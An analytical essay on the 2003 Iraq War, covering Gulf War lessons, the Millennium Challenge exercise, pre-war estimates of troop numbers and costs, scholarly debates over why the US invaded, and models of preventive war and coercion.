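Many American officers and defence experts concluded from the Gulf War that a "revolution in military affairs" had begun. They expected that precise air and missile strikes would dominate future wars, that the side with better information about the enemy would win, and that big tank battles would matter much less. Some wanted to move money from heavy ground forces to sensors, networks and long-range weapons, even if this left less for training.

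Powell and his fellow generals drew a more cautious lesson from the same war. Wilson Quarterly's *A Less than Splendid Little War* describes them presenting it as a model for the future too, but their first lesson was that a war needs clearly stated objectives. Powell also wanted overwhelming force. By 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, was more attracted by the idea that speed and technology could replace large numbers of troops.

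Biddle argued that both sides in the debate over the Gulf War misunderstood why so few coalition soldiers died. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign, so it had not simply destroyed the Iraqi army in advance. At least 600 of those tanks belonged to divisions that fought back, more tanks than Germany had in Normandy in July 1944. Better American tanks could not explain the result either, because the Marines used an older model without the newest sights, armour and ammunition, yet lost fewer tanks than the Army. In exercises in the Mojave Desert, Army units with the newest tank usually lost to a well-trained force playing an enemy with inferior tanks.

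Biddle proposed that so few attackers died because technology and skill had multiplied each other's effects. Iraqi incompetence alone could not explain it, because other armies had fought just as badly and still killed many more attackers. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The sand could not stop a tank round, and it made the positions visible from thousands of metres away to American crews with thermal sights. Iraqi outposts also failed to report that the Americans were coming. This was especially harmful because weeks of bombing had taught Iraqi crews to stay out of their vehicles, so many tanks were probably empty when the ground attack began.

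Biddle tested this explanation on the Battle of 73 Easting, fought in a sandstorm on 26 February 1991. An American cavalry regiment attacked a Republican Guard brigade, destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one of its own to Iraqi fire. The Institute for Defense Analyses and the Army had built a detailed computer model of the battle, which analysts could rerun with different levels of skill and equipment.

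| Iraqi mistakes | American side | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions and no warning | As in the real battle | 2 |
| None | As in the real battle | Almost 50 |
| No warning | As in the real battle | 5 |
| Poor positions | As in the real battle | About 2 |
| Poor positions | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Poor positions and no warning | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions and no warning | No thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
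| Poor positions and no warning | Full technology, but a strung-out formation | More than 25 |

When the simulated Iraqis corrected both mistakes, the Americans lost more than 70 per cent of their vehicles despite their technology. When the Iraqis corrected only one, the Americans still won with few losses. The figures come from one battle on open desert, and Biddle acknowledged that a simulation is less realistic than observing real events. But they support his main point, that a military's equipment is a poor guide to its losses unless one also knows how well the enemy fights.

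Biddle thought the United States could beat other armies with very low losses too, since plenty were as unskilled as Iraq's. But he expected outcomes to vary more from war to war, because no country can choose how competent its enemies will be. The 2003 invasion, which reached Baghdad in three weeks, is consistent with his argument. Biddle was writing about battle and deliberately left aside the Gulf War's "disappointing political outcome", so his article did not warn about the occupation. It did undermine the belief that technology alone had made it possible to win wars with few losses, one of the main arguments for sending a smaller force.

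### Millennium Challenge

In the summer of 2002 the American military held Millennium Challenge, an exercise against an enemy who did not make Iraq's mistakes. Joint Forces Command, which developed new ways of fighting for all the services, spent about $250 million on it. The exercise combined computer simulation with real troops and involved 13,500 people. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, an unnamed state in the Persian Gulf. General William Kernan, the head of Joint Forces Command, told reporters that Van Riper's side was free to win.

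When the American side sent an ultimatum, Van Riper attacked first. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them. Then he fired a mass of missiles at the fleet and sent in swarms of small boats. The simulation recorded sixteen American ships sunk, including an aircraft carrier.

The controllers restored the fleet and continued the exercise. They told Van Riper to place air-defence equipment where American forces could destroy it, and they stopped him from shooting at aircraft bringing in troops. He gave up his command partway through and complained that the organisers had scripted an American victory.

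Joint Forces Command replied that it had thousands of troops in the field for a limited time and could not end their training after the first few days. Its officers also said that the simulation had put the ships unrealistically close to shore and not represented their defences properly. These were good reasons to restart the exercise and to be careful about the number of ships sunk, but they did not justify treating the rest of the exercise as a fair test of the new methods. The command later admitted in its own report that the controllers had restricted the enemy so much that they had scripted the ending.

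Millennium Challenge is better evidence of the military's attitude than of how the Iraq war would go. Van Riper, playing the enemy, could expose weaknesses in the organisers' ideas, and they chose to limit him. The exercise was a poor forecast of the invasion, in which Saddam's forces attempted nothing like Van Riper's attack, and planners could learn little from it about governing Iraq afterwards.

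### How many troops

Estimates of the troops needed in Iraq varied widely, partly because some were for the invasion and others for the occupation. General Anthony Zinni ran Central Command, the headquarters responsible for the Middle East, until 2000. *Post-Saddam Iraq* (Strother 2006) recounts that Zinni later said his plan had called for 400,000 troops because he wanted to "flood the towns and villages" and expected security to be the first problem. His successor, Tommy Franks, initially planned for 385,000, but Rumsfeld insisted on far fewer.

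| Estimate | Troops | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Zinni's plan | 400,000 | Invasion and early security |
| Franks's first version | 385,000 | Invasion |
| Force Rumsfeld approved | About 160,000 | Invasion |
| Early projections | 75,000–100,000 | Occupation |
| General Shinseki | "Several hundred thousand" | Occupation |
| Actual level | About 125,000–160,000 | Occupation |

On 25 February 2003 a Senate committee asked General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, how many troops the occupation of Iraq would need. Shinseki, who had commanded peacekeepers in Bosnia, estimated several hundred thousand, explaining that Iraq was a large country with ethnic tensions that could cause trouble.

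Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, now deputy secretary of defense, told a House committee that this was "wildly off the mark". He found it hard to conceive that keeping order after the war would take more troops than winning it. He said Iraq had no record of ethnic militias fighting each other as they had in Bosnia. He expected most Iraqis to welcome the Americans, and he expected other countries to help with reconstruction.

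Kosovo was a recent counterexample to his general claim. NATO had won there without ground combat, then needed tens of thousands of soldiers to keep the peace. An army can win by destroying or scattering the enemy's forces, but afterwards someone has to guard hospitals, borders, ministries and weapons stores across the country.

The Heritage Foundation's *Post-Conflict Operations from Europe to Iraq* objects to judging the occupation by what people assumed before it began. That is a fair caution about Shinseki's estimate of several hundred thousand soldiers, because the United States never sent that many and nobody knows whether they would have prevented the insurgency. But Wolfowitz had little evidence when he confidently dismissed the need for them.

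### How much money

In September 2002 Lawrence Lindsey, President Bush's chief economic adviser, told the Wall Street Journal that a war with Iraq might cost between $100 billion and $200 billion. Mitch Daniels, the White House budget director, called this very high. Lindsey left the government in December, and at the end of that month Daniels estimated the cost at $50 billion to $60 billion. Brookings' *The Economic Costs of a War in Iraq* reports that Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, doubted the war would do more than modest economic damage, because "this is not Vietnam or Korea".

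Crane and Terrill cite a Congressional Budget Office estimate of $17 billion to $46 billion for each year of occupation, depending on whether the United States kept 75,000 or 200,000 troops in Iraq. Either way, the cost was roughly $230,000 per soldier per year. Three years with the larger force would have cost more than twice Daniels's estimate for the whole war, so the official figure depended on most of the troops leaving quickly.

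In December 2002 the economist William Nordhaus forecast a much wider range of costs. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Official Projections Underestimate Cost of Iraq War According to American Academy Report* (2002) gives his range as $99 billion over ten years in a favourable case and more than $1.9 trillion in an unfavourable one. The favourable case included $50 billion for the fighting, $75 billion for the occupation and a small economic benefit from cheaper oil. The unfavourable case included $140 billion for the fighting, $500 billion for the occupation and $391 billion for a weaker economy, but the largest item was $778 billion of damage from disrupted oil markets.

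About three-fifths of Nordhaus's high estimate came from an oil shock and its economic effects. The eventual bill was much nearer to that estimate than to his low one, but mainly because the fighting and the occupation lasted so long, not because of an oil shock. His method was still better than giving one low number, because it separated the cost of winning from the cost of what might follow, and he knew that governments had often underestimated the cost of wars.

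### The warnings

After American and British forces bombed Iraq in December 1998, Zinni noticed that Central Command had a plan to defeat the Iraqi army but none to rebuild the country. He asked what would happen if Saddam fell, and the resulting exercise, Desert Crossing, took place on 28–30 June 1999, according to the Hoover Institution. More than 70 people took part, including officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the National Security Council and the CIA.

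The participants concluded that rivals might compete for power, Iraq might break up along religious or ethnic lines, and neighbouring states might interfere. Some groups expected widespread bloodshed as factions tried to eliminate their enemies. Restoring order and securing the borders might not be enough if Iraqis saw the new government as weak or as a foreign creation. According to the report, democracy was not feasible, though a more pluralistic government might be.

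Zinni says that he asked the State Department and other civilian agencies to help turn the exercise into a reconstruction plan, with civilian offices in all eighteen Iraqi provinces, but that they were not interested. Before the invasion he telephoned his old headquarters, Central Command, to recommend the exercise, and was told, "Never heard of it." General Victor Renuart, who helped plan the invasion, says instead that the planners considered its conclusions and rejected them because they required three armoured divisions, when the planners wanted one.

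Crane and Terrill finished their study in February 2003, a month before the invasion. They warned of a real and serious possibility of "winning the war and losing the peace." They expected some gratitude for Saddam's removal, but thought it would fade and that violent resistance would become more likely the longer American troops stayed. A small group of terrorists could provoke the troops into arrests and searches that would turn more Iraqis against the Americans. Leaving too early could cause a civil war. They also advised against breaking up the regular Iraqi army, one of the country's few national institutions, because its unemployed soldiers might join ethnic or tribal militias.

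Crane and Terrill drew much of their argument from earlier American operations. In Panama in 1989, the Army attacked 27 targets in one night and quickly overthrew Manuel Noriega. But it had assigned a single battalion of military police to run a detention facility, guard convoys and important buildings, and be ready to restore order. With the Panamanian Defense Force gone, looting spread through the country. In Haiti, where the Army planned much better, civilian agencies could not maintain the results after the troops left in 1996. They listed 135 tasks that someone would have to perform in Iraq, from securing the country to handing it back, and urged the government to commit resources "well before the first shot is fired".

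The intelligence agencies had reached similar conclusions a month earlier. In January 2003 the National Intelligence Council, which prepares their joint assessments, circulated two papers on Iraq and the region after Saddam. It expected that building a democracy would be long, difficult and probably turbulent. It saw a significant chance that Iraqi groups would fight each other unless an occupying force stopped them. It also thought former members of the regime might ally with terrorists or wage a guerrilla war. The Senate Intelligence Committee released the papers in 2007.

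*After Saddam Hussein* (Jennings, 2003), a report for the United States Institute of Peace, advised the US government to have a political strategy ready before it invaded Iraq and to prepare for an occupation of up to two years.

### Foresight and hindsight

The writers who predicted the failure also predicted things that did not happen. Crane and Terrill thought Saddam might destroy Iraq's oil industry and that the invasion might create millions of refugees. They took suicide bombing seriously but mainly feared it from Shi'ites, while Sunni jihadists carried out most of the early attacks. Brookings' *Lesson from a Future War with Iraq* describes a war game held before the invasion that featured Iraqi missile attacks on Israel and fighting between Kurds and Turks. An official who read all of this would have found many possible disasters, with few reliable estimates of how likely each one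 was.

Even people who expected trouble underestimated its scale. Crane and Terrill reported initial projections of about 100,000 occupation troops and called all such figures speculative, but did not propose a much larger number. They thought a mass uprising was unlikely for at least the first year, which was roughly right. The first large Shi'ite revolt came in April 2004, but by then a mostly Sunni insurgency had been growing for months.

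Officials also had some reason to distrust pessimists. Casualty forecasts for the Gulf War had been far too high, and in the autumn of 2001 commentators warned of an Afghan quagmire shortly before Kabul fell. But those pessimists had mostly misjudged how hard it would be to win, while the warnings about Iraq were mostly about the aftermath of victory, which the United States had handled much less well. The looting in Panama, the relapse in Haiti and the long deployments in Bosnia and Kosovo were a better guide to the occupation than the Taliban's quick collapse.

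The American government could foresee the danger of disorder and factional violence in early 2003, because the Army's own researchers, a Central Command exercise and the intelligence agencies had all described it, but it could not predict the war's length or cost with any precision. It could reasonably have accepted that danger, but it would then have needed troops and money in reserve. Central Command's 2002 invasion slides, which the National Security Archive published, listed establishing a secure environment as a task for after the fighting, but projected that only 5,000 American troops would remain in Iraq by December 2006. About 140,000 were there that month.

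## Whether primacy caused the invasion of Iraq

In the year before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, President George W. Bush and his advisers called Saddam Hussein's weapons a danger their country could not tolerate. American search teams failed to find them after the invasion. Scholars still disagree about whether the administration sincerely feared Iraq or mainly wanted to preserve and display American power.

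The historian Joseph Stieb (2023), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, sorts these scholars into a security school and a hegemony school. By "hegemony" they mostly mean primacy, since they ask what Washington wanted, not whether other countries accepted its leadership. Stieb adds two related disputes, over whether Bush's diplomacy in the months before the war was a real attempt to avoid it and over how much the neoconservatives in and around his administration mattered.

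Scholars can see only a fraction of the records, so both schools rely on much the same memoranda, memoirs and interviews. Stieb finds that the security school generally accepts officials' accounts of their own motives unless other evidence contradicts them. The hegemony school gives more weight to what those officials wanted before 2001, arguing that people who started an unpopular war have good reason to present their motives favorably.

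### The case for fear

Melvyn Leffler, the most prominent historian of the security school, interviewed many of Bush's officials for *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023). The officials had visited the ruins of the World Trade Center and met bereaved families, and they expected another attack. Deudney and Ikenberry point out in *Realism, Liberalism and the Iraq War* (2017) that letters containing anthrax, posted within weeks of 11 September, made biological terrorism seem a credible threat. Leffler concludes that Bush went to war to rid Iraq of its weapons, its links to terrorists and its unpredictable ruler. He gives little weight to any wish to spread democracy.

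Bush wrote in his memoirs that before the September 11 attacks Saddam had been "a problem America might have been able to manage". Afterwards he thought Iraq combined more dangers than any other state, because it supported terrorists, threatened its neighbours, hated the United States and sought weapons of mass destruction. Saddam had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and obstructed United Nations inspectors for much of the 1990s, so there was some basis for suspecting that he sought such weapons. The political scientist Hakan Tunc argues that overthrowing such a minor rival would not have changed the global balance of power, which makes hegemony an unlikely motive for the invasion.

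A president's memoirs are weak evidence of why he started a war that turned out badly. Leffler's stronger evidence is that Bush did little about Iraq in his first nine months in office, although several of his senior officials had long wanted Saddam gone. That doesn't depend on anyone's candour, and it suggests that the September 11 attacks changed policy.

Fear of terrorism does less to explain why the United States chose to invade Iraq, which had no part in the September 11 attacks. In January 2002 Peter Rodman, a Pentagon official, told Douglas Feith, the department's head of policy, that his staff had found few direct links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Iran sponsored terrorism more actively than Iraq, and North Korea was closer to having nuclear weapons.

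### What the government believed about Iraqi weapons

The administration made two distinct claims: that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and that it was trying again to build a nuclear weapon.

Many people, including opponents of the war, believed that Iraq had at least some chemical or biological weapons. The journalist Robert Draper found that almost everyone in Bush's inner circle was convinced of it, according to a discussion of his book *To Start a War* on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. The analysts who knew most about the subject could not find persuasive evidence, and Draper blames George Tenet, the CIA director, for suppressing their doubts.

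The nuclear claim was shakier. After the Gulf War, inspectors had destroyed most of Iraq's capacity to build a bomb. In February 2002 British intelligence judged that Iraq would need at least five years to produce a nuclear device even if it escaped sanctions, according to a document cited in *Why did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?* (Butt 2019). That September, the American National Intelligence Council thought Iraq was unlikely to make enough material for a deliverable weapon before the second half of the decade. Calm officials could take this estimate as a reason to wait, while frightened ones could take it as a warning that Iraq might have enough material as early as 2005.

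The public case for war was much less careful. Officials said that Iraq had bought 60,000 aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, though experts at the Departments of Energy and State thought they were for rockets. They described mobile biological laboratories on the word of a defector codenamed Curveball, whom German intelligence considered unreliable. Bush also repeated a British report that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, and documents supporting the story turned out to be forgeries.

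Butt, a political scientist of the hegemony school, goes further and argues, too strongly, that American intelligence contradicted the administration. The agencies' joint estimate of October 2002, which Congress requested because the White House had not, concluded that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question. The agencies were badly wrong, and the administration then removed many of the doubts they had expressed.

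The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and ended its nuclear programme the same year. The group recovered some old chemical shells and thought Saddam hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended. These findings do not settle why Bush invaded, because he could have feared weapons that did not exist.

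### The case for a demonstration of power

Butt argues that the invasion was a "performative war", meant mainly to impress an audience beyond Iraq. In his account, a hegemon depends on other states believing that nobody can safely defy it. The United States had that reputation until September 2001, when nineteen men with box cutters humiliated the country. Its leaders then felt they had to restore the reputation by winning a war.

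Butt thinks the war in Afghanistan was not enough, because the Taliban were weak and everyone expected the United States to retaliate against them. Iraq had a larger army, had survived one war with America and was still defiant. If the United States wanted to be seen winning a fight, no concession could have protected Saddam. Butt compares this with prisons, where inmates sometimes attack someone over nothing in particular so that the others will leave them alone.

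His best documents date from the weeks after the attacks:

- On 13 September Rumsfeld observed that Iraq had infrastructure worth striking, unlike Afghanistan, and that damaging it could make governments that supported terrorists reconsider.
- On 18 September Feith warned Rumsfeld that hitting only the weakest sponsor of terrorism might look like "a sign of weakness rather than strength".
- At the end of the month Rumsfeld proposed to Bush that the war's goals include new regimes in Afghanistan and "another key State (or two)", to help change policies elsewhere.

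Rumsfeld supposedly said on the evening of the attacks that the country needed to "bomb something else" to show it was strong, but this blunter remark comes from a book published eleven years later. The memoranda are more reliable, and they show that senior Pentagon officials wanted to attack Iraq for its effect on others well before anyone had prepared the detailed case about weapons.

They do not show that Bush had made up his mind. He attacked Afghanistan and left Iraq for later. Rumsfeld also saw the demonstration as a way to improve security, since he wanted to use it to warn governments to stop helping terrorists. An official could fear the next attack and think that a display of force was the best way to prevent it.

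David Lake, a political scientist who explains the war as a failure of bargaining, doubted that the administration would have valued the act of fighting itself at more than the $50 billion it expected to spend. Butt replies that Lake only assumes this. Butt is right that nobody knows how much Bush valued reputation. But Lake's objection also shows how much the demonstration theory depends on optimism about the cost, because a war for show is far more tempting at $50 billion than at ten times that.

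Stephen Wertheim, a historian of American foreign policy, makes a broader argument in "Iraq and the Pathologies of Primacy" (2023), tracing the invasion to the aim of discouraging other countries from ever challenging American dominance. Writers who share his view often begin with the 1992 draft of the Defense Planning Guidance and the open letters of the late 1990s in which Rumsfeld, Paul Wolfowitz and others called for Saddam's overthrow. These documents are good evidence that primacy made such officials hostile to Iraq. But most policymakers in Washington accepted primacy during the 1990s, when hardly anyone proposed invading Iraq.

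### Whether the diplomacy was sincere

If Bush would have accepted a disarmed Iraq under Saddam, the security school is probably right about him. His diplomacy in the autumn and winter of 2002–03 is the closest available test of whether he would have.

On 12 September 2002, Bush told the United Nations that Iraq must readmit weapons inspectors or face the overthrow of its government. Colin Powell, now secretary of state, and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, had urged him to do so. Congress authorised force in October, inspectors returned in November, and American troops gathered nearby. Condoleezza Rice called this "coercive diplomacy", the use of threats to change another government's behaviour.

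Leffler believes Bush was still undecided. Bush went to the United Nations over the objections of Dick Cheney and Rumsfeld, knowing that inspections might leave Saddam in power for a while. In Leffler's account, Bush decided on war only in January 2003, after Iraq had failed to comply fully. Michael Mazarr, who wrote *Leap of Faith*, thinks the administration had irrevocably committed itself to Saddam's downfall by December 2001, though without a formal decision. Richard Haass, then the State Department's director of policy planning, places the decision in July 2002.

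A British record from that July supports the earlier dates. Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, told Blair and his senior colleagues that Washington now saw military action as inevitable, and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". He had no obvious reason to discredit an ally in a private meeting, but he was describing his impression of the administration, not an order from Bush.

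Scholars can also read the same document in opposite ways. Blair's letter to Bush of 11 October 2001, which said they needed to deal with Saddam but could devise a strategy for later, is compatible with two readings. Stieb notes that Leffler sees two leaders in no hurry to fight, while Butt sees them agreeing on the goal and postponing the war.

The administration's response to the inspections is more revealing, because Bush became more determined to go to war as the inspectors learned more. Between November 2002 and March 2003 they made more than 700 visits to over 500 sites and found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Butt reports that the inspectors begged the American and British governments for intelligence and got little beyond three dozen suspected locations, none of which contained weapons. A government that went to war because it was uncertain about Iraq should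 have become less eager as these findings came in.

Several people close to the process had already suspected that inspections might resolve the dispute without a war. Powell warned Bush in August 2002 that if he went to the United Nations, "they might be able to solve it", and then there would be no war. Feith told a military commander that the strategy for Iraq ruled out accepting surrender.

Some of Butt's evidence on this point is weaker. He interviewed former intelligence officials and inspectors in 2018, when it was already known that the weapons did not exist. Iraq's cooperation before the invasion was also incomplete. Hans Blix, the chief United Nations inspector, reported in January 2003 that Iraq had opened its sites but still did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. The inspectors had good access largely because the United States had an army waiting in Kuwait, and it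 could not keep that army there indefinitely.

In early March Blix estimated that the remaining inspection work would take months, and Bush would not wait. On 17 March he gave Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq, without offering them the chance to disarm and stay. Stieb suggests that Bush was so sure Saddam would fail the test that setting it amounted to a decision for war. That seems the fairest reading. Bush may well have hoped to avoid an invasion, but there is little sign that he would have let Saddam pass.

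### Neoconservatives, liberals and realists

Neoconservatives wanted the United States to keep its primacy, act alone when necessary and use its power to spread democracy. Wolfowitz was the most senior of them in the administration. In July 2003 Senator Joseph Biden, who had voted to authorise the war, said that the neoconservatives had "captured the heart and mind of the President".

The political scientist Frank Harvey has argued that this account was convenient for politicians who had supported the war, because it blamed a small group for a decision that many had endorsed. Bush, Cheney and Rumsfeld had more authority than Wolfowitz, and most scholars do not consider any of the three a neoconservative. Ivo Daalder and James Lindsay, who wrote an early study of Bush's foreign policy, call them assertive nationalists, willing to defeat threats but generally reluctant to remake other societies.

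Andrew Flibbert makes the best case for the neoconservatives' influence. He argues that Wolfowitz, Feith and Lewis Libby, Cheney's chief of staff, supplied the ideas that connected Iraq to terrorism when Powell and Rice doubted that Iraq should be the focus. Without that connection, attacking a country that had no part in the 11 September attacks would have made little sense. Flibbert may be right about how Iraq reached the top of the agenda, but the president still had to be persuaded. According to Draper, Wolfowitz and Libby at first imagined Iraqi rebels winning with the help of American air strikes, and did not want a full invasion.

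Scholars also disagree about what kind of ideology was behind the war. Realists explain international politics mainly by states' pursuit of power and security, and many realist professors opposed the invasion. John Mearsheimer and Stephen Walt, among others, blamed the war on liberalism. They argued that the United States, with no rival to restrain it, set out to turn other countries into democracies.

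Deudney and Ikenberry object that these critics speak for only one branch of realism, which expects order to come from a balance of power. An older branch expects it to come from one dominant state. Such a state has to stop challengers from emerging, especially in valuable regions. Because its forces are limited, it should fight where victory will impress the most onlookers. Iraq suited this reasoning well because it was a hostile state in a region with about two-thirds of the world's recoverable oil, sanctions had weakened it, and a swift victory would show off American weapons to Iran and North Korea.

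Deudney and Ikenberry point out that Cheney, Rumsfeld and Wolfowitz had worked for years on strategies to maintain American primacy. The United States had also relied on monarchies and dictatorships in the Gulf for decades with little concern for democracy there. In their view, democracy became prominent as the occupation went wrong and the administration needed both a plan for Iraq and an argument for staying.

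Butt likewise says that officials stressed democracy only after the invasion began. Yet on 26 February 2003, three weeks before the invasion, Bush said in a speech about Iraq that "the world has a clear interest in the spread of democratic values". So democracy was more than an afterthought, at least for him. Deudney and Ikenberry's description fits Cheney and Rumsfeld better than it fits Bush, whose opinion mattered most.

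They also qualify the claim that primacy caused the war, since they find it hard to imagine the invasion without 11 September and the prospect of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. They classify that fear as realist too, which helps their case against liberalism as a cause but brings them close to Leffler's view of how the attacks affected policy.

Wolfowitz said after the fall of Baghdad that the government had settled on weapons because they were "the one issue that everyone could agree on". Critics often quote this as a confession that the weapons were a pretext. It also suggests that officials had different reasons for supporting the war, as the contributor to Duck of Minerva argues. If so, each school can find genuine documents to support its explanation, and it is probably a mistake to assume the administration had a single motive.

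### Preventive war under uncertainty

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro model when a strong state will attack a weaker one that may be arming in secret. They use the model to explain how fear and superior power could together have led to the invasion of Iraq. Monteiro also argued that unipolarity leaves minor powers without a protector.

Their model is a game between two states, but a simplified version is enough to show the reasoning. Let *q* be the chance, in the strong state's estimation, that its opponent is building the weapon. Let *L* be the loss it would suffer if the opponent succeeded, and *C* the cost of a war to prevent it. Attacking looks worthwhile when

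*q* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *q* > *C* / *L*.

If war would do the strong state half as much harm as the loss, attacking makes sense only if the state puts the chance of the weapon above 50 per cent. The threshold falls to 5 per cent if war would do a twentieth as much harm.

If a weapons programme would be easy to see, the weaker state knows that starting one would bring an attack, so it doesn't start one and there is no war. If it can hide the programme, it may gamble on finishing the weapon before anyone notices. If it did this too often, the strong state would always attack, but if it never did, the strong state would stop worrying and cheating would become safe. In equilibrium, the weaker state arms just often enough that a strong state without proof is indifferent between attacking and not attacking, so *q* equals *C* / *L*.

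In Debs and Monteiro's model, when the expected losses from war are a twentieth of the loss the attacker fears, a state attacked without proof will not have been arming 95 per cent of the time. When they are half the feared loss, the figure falls to 50 per cent. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely it is to hit a state that was not arming. An effective threat deters most states from arming, but the attacker must still carry it out occasionally to keep it believable.

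Each school explains part of the model. The attacks of 11 September raised American estimates of both the likelihood of a hidden weapon and the harm it could do, and this fear gave the administration a motive for war. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney wanted the government to treat even a 1 per cent chance of terrorists getting such a weapon as a certainty. American military superiority and the quick victories since 1991 kept the expected cost of war low, which made acting on that fear seem feasible.

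Rough arithmetic shows how much the war's expected cost mattered. A government willing to fight over a 1 per cent chance of disaster must think the disaster would be at least a hundred times as costly as the war. At the White House's estimate of $50 billion to $60 billion, that implies a loss of $5 trillion to $6 trillion, which is plausible for a nuclear attack on an American city. Had officials used William Nordhaus's high estimate of $1.9 trillion for the war, fear of the same loss would have justified it only if they put the chance at about one in three or higher. Cheney made no such calculation, and no one can price such a loss precisely.

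The expected toll of a war also helps explain why the administration chose Iraq. North Korea was the more advanced nuclear threat, but it could shell Seoul, the South Korean capital, within minutes of an attack. The administration feared great harm from both countries, but only Iraq looked possible to invade without heavy losses.

Primacy probably also increased what the United States feared it would lose. Lake thinks the underlying quarrel was over whether Iraq or the United States would dominate the Gulf. A nuclear-armed Iraq would have made it much harder for American forces to protect or coerce anyone there. That would have mattered less if the United States had not taken responsibility for the region. Ambition and fear are therefore harder to separate than the division into schools suggests.

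The model fits the nuclear claim best, because chemical weapons would not have changed the balance of power nearly as much, but the nuclear claim also had the poorest evidence. The inspections are another problem for the model, because they made Iraq's activities more visible, which should have favoured peace. The explanation could still hold if officials expected Saddam to fool the inspectors, as he had before the Gulf War, but then almost nothing the inspectors reported could have changed the officials' minds. Butt also objects that Debs and Monteiro rely on public speeches and Rice's memoirs as evidence of Washington's motives. Debs and Monteiro show convincingly how a frightened and powerful government could reason its way into attacking an unarmed state, but it is harder to establish that Bush reasoned that way.

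### Why the invasion came in 2003

If unipolarity alone had caused the invasion of Iraq, the United States should have invaded sooner. It had no rival from 1991 on, and it was in conflict with Saddam throughout. In 1998 Congress passed and President Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made Saddam's removal official American policy. When Iraq stopped cooperating with inspectors the same year, Clinton responded with four days of bombing, not an invasion.

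The hegemony school can reasonably answer that advocates of primacy may have wanted to overthrow Saddam all along but lacked the votes, the public support and the president to do it. On that view, 11 September gave them an opportunity rather than a motive. This would explain the delay, but it also implies that primacy alone could not have produced the war. The explanation fits the Pentagon better than Bush, who had shown little urgency about Iraq before the attacks.

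The attacks could not have caused the war alone either. After years of sanctions, air patrols and failed inspections, much of Washington had come to believe that containing Iraq was not working. Stieb, who has written a book about this consensus, thinks it made Saddam an obvious candidate when Bush began looking for threats beyond Afghanistan. If the United States had settled its dispute with Iraq in the 1990s, its government might have been just as frightened in 2001 but looked elsewhere.

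American military superiority was probably necessary for the invasion. Both schools consider an invasion of Iraq during the Cold War far-fetched, since Baghdad had a friendship treaty with Moscow and lay a few hundred miles from Soviet territory. The superpowers did overthrow weaker governments, as the Soviet Union did in Afghanistan and the United States in Grenada, but they chose places where the other was unlikely to fight. The risk of Soviet intervention disappeared in 1991, so American superiority can explain why Bush was able to invade, and part of why he thought it would be easy, but not why he decided to do it.

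## Why threats from the strongest state often failed

Saddam Hussein and Slobodan Milošević both refused American demands and ended up in wars they had no chance of winning. A successful threat gets a state what it wants without a war, so a superpower that often has to carry out its threats gains less from its strength than one would expect from its budget.

These threats were attempts at compellence, which means making another party change what it is doing, whereas deterrence means stopping it from acting in the first place. The economist Thomas Schelling, who drew the distinction in 1960, pointed out that a threat has to leave the other side a choice. A gunman who orders someone to stop must also convince her that he won't shoot if she does. A very strong state can easily convince others that it will punish refusal, but it has more trouble convincing them that it will leave them alone if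 they comply.

### Goliath's curse

The political scientist Todd Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, traced many failed threats to the target's fear that giving in would show it could be pushed and might invite more demands. A challenger could compensate for this risk by asking for less or offering something in return. But Sechser argued that militarily strong challengers are more likely to underestimate how much the target worries about its reputation, so they offer too little.

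An example with invented numbers shows how a weak state could reasonably choose a war it expects to lose. A demand would cost the target 10. If it concedes, five more demands of the same size may follow, each with probability *q*, so the expected cost of conceding is 10 + (5 × *q* × 10). The target could reasonably fight if its total expected losses from war are lower than that.

| Challenger | Cost of war to the target | *q* | Expected cost of conceding | Cheaper choice |
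|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 30 | 0.2 | 20 | Concede |
| Strong | 45 | 0.8 | 50 | Fight |
| Strong, with a credible assurance | 45 | 0.5 | 35 | Concede |

The strong challenger would do more damage in a war, but it is also more likely to make further demands, because making them is easier for it. In the last row, the challenger is just as strong, but the target concedes because it has some reason to think the demands will stop.

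The example's result depends heavily on the assumption that fighting ends the later demands. If each of the five demands still had a probability *r* of arriving after the war, the weak state would lose 45 + 50*r* by fighting the strong challenger, which is less than 50 only if *r* is below 0.1. To choose war, a weak state therefore has to believe that even a lost war would almost completely discourage its opponent from returning.

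Sechser's main example is Finland's war with the Soviet Union. In 1939 Stalin demanded a naval base, several islands and a border further from Leningrad. The Finns refused, fought for more than three months and had to give up more land than he had asked for. But Finland remained independent, and Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* puts Soviet deaths at perhaps 127,000. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet garrisons that autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed them the following year. The Baltic states were weaker than Finland and might have lost their independence anyway, but their fate shows why a government might fear later demands more than the first one.

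Standing firm does not always make sense, even for a state that cares about its reputation. The political scientist Daniel Treisman (2004) modelled a state with several potential enemies and limited resources. It may have to appease one opponent to keep deterring the others. When fighting is very damaging, appeasement is the only stable outcome in his models. Iraq, with Iran next door and rebellious regions at home, was in roughly this position.

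### Why a strong state asks for too much

Sechser's later model concentrates on the challenger's decision about how much to demand. The challenger does not know whether its target is "tough", meaning that it would suffer relatively little from a war, or "weak". It can make a small demand that either kind of target would accept, or a large one that only a weak target would accept. Let *w* and *t* be the costs of war to a weak and a tough target, and *c* the cost to the challenger. The large demand is the better gamble when the chance that the target is tough is less than

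(*w* − *t*) / (*w* + *c*).

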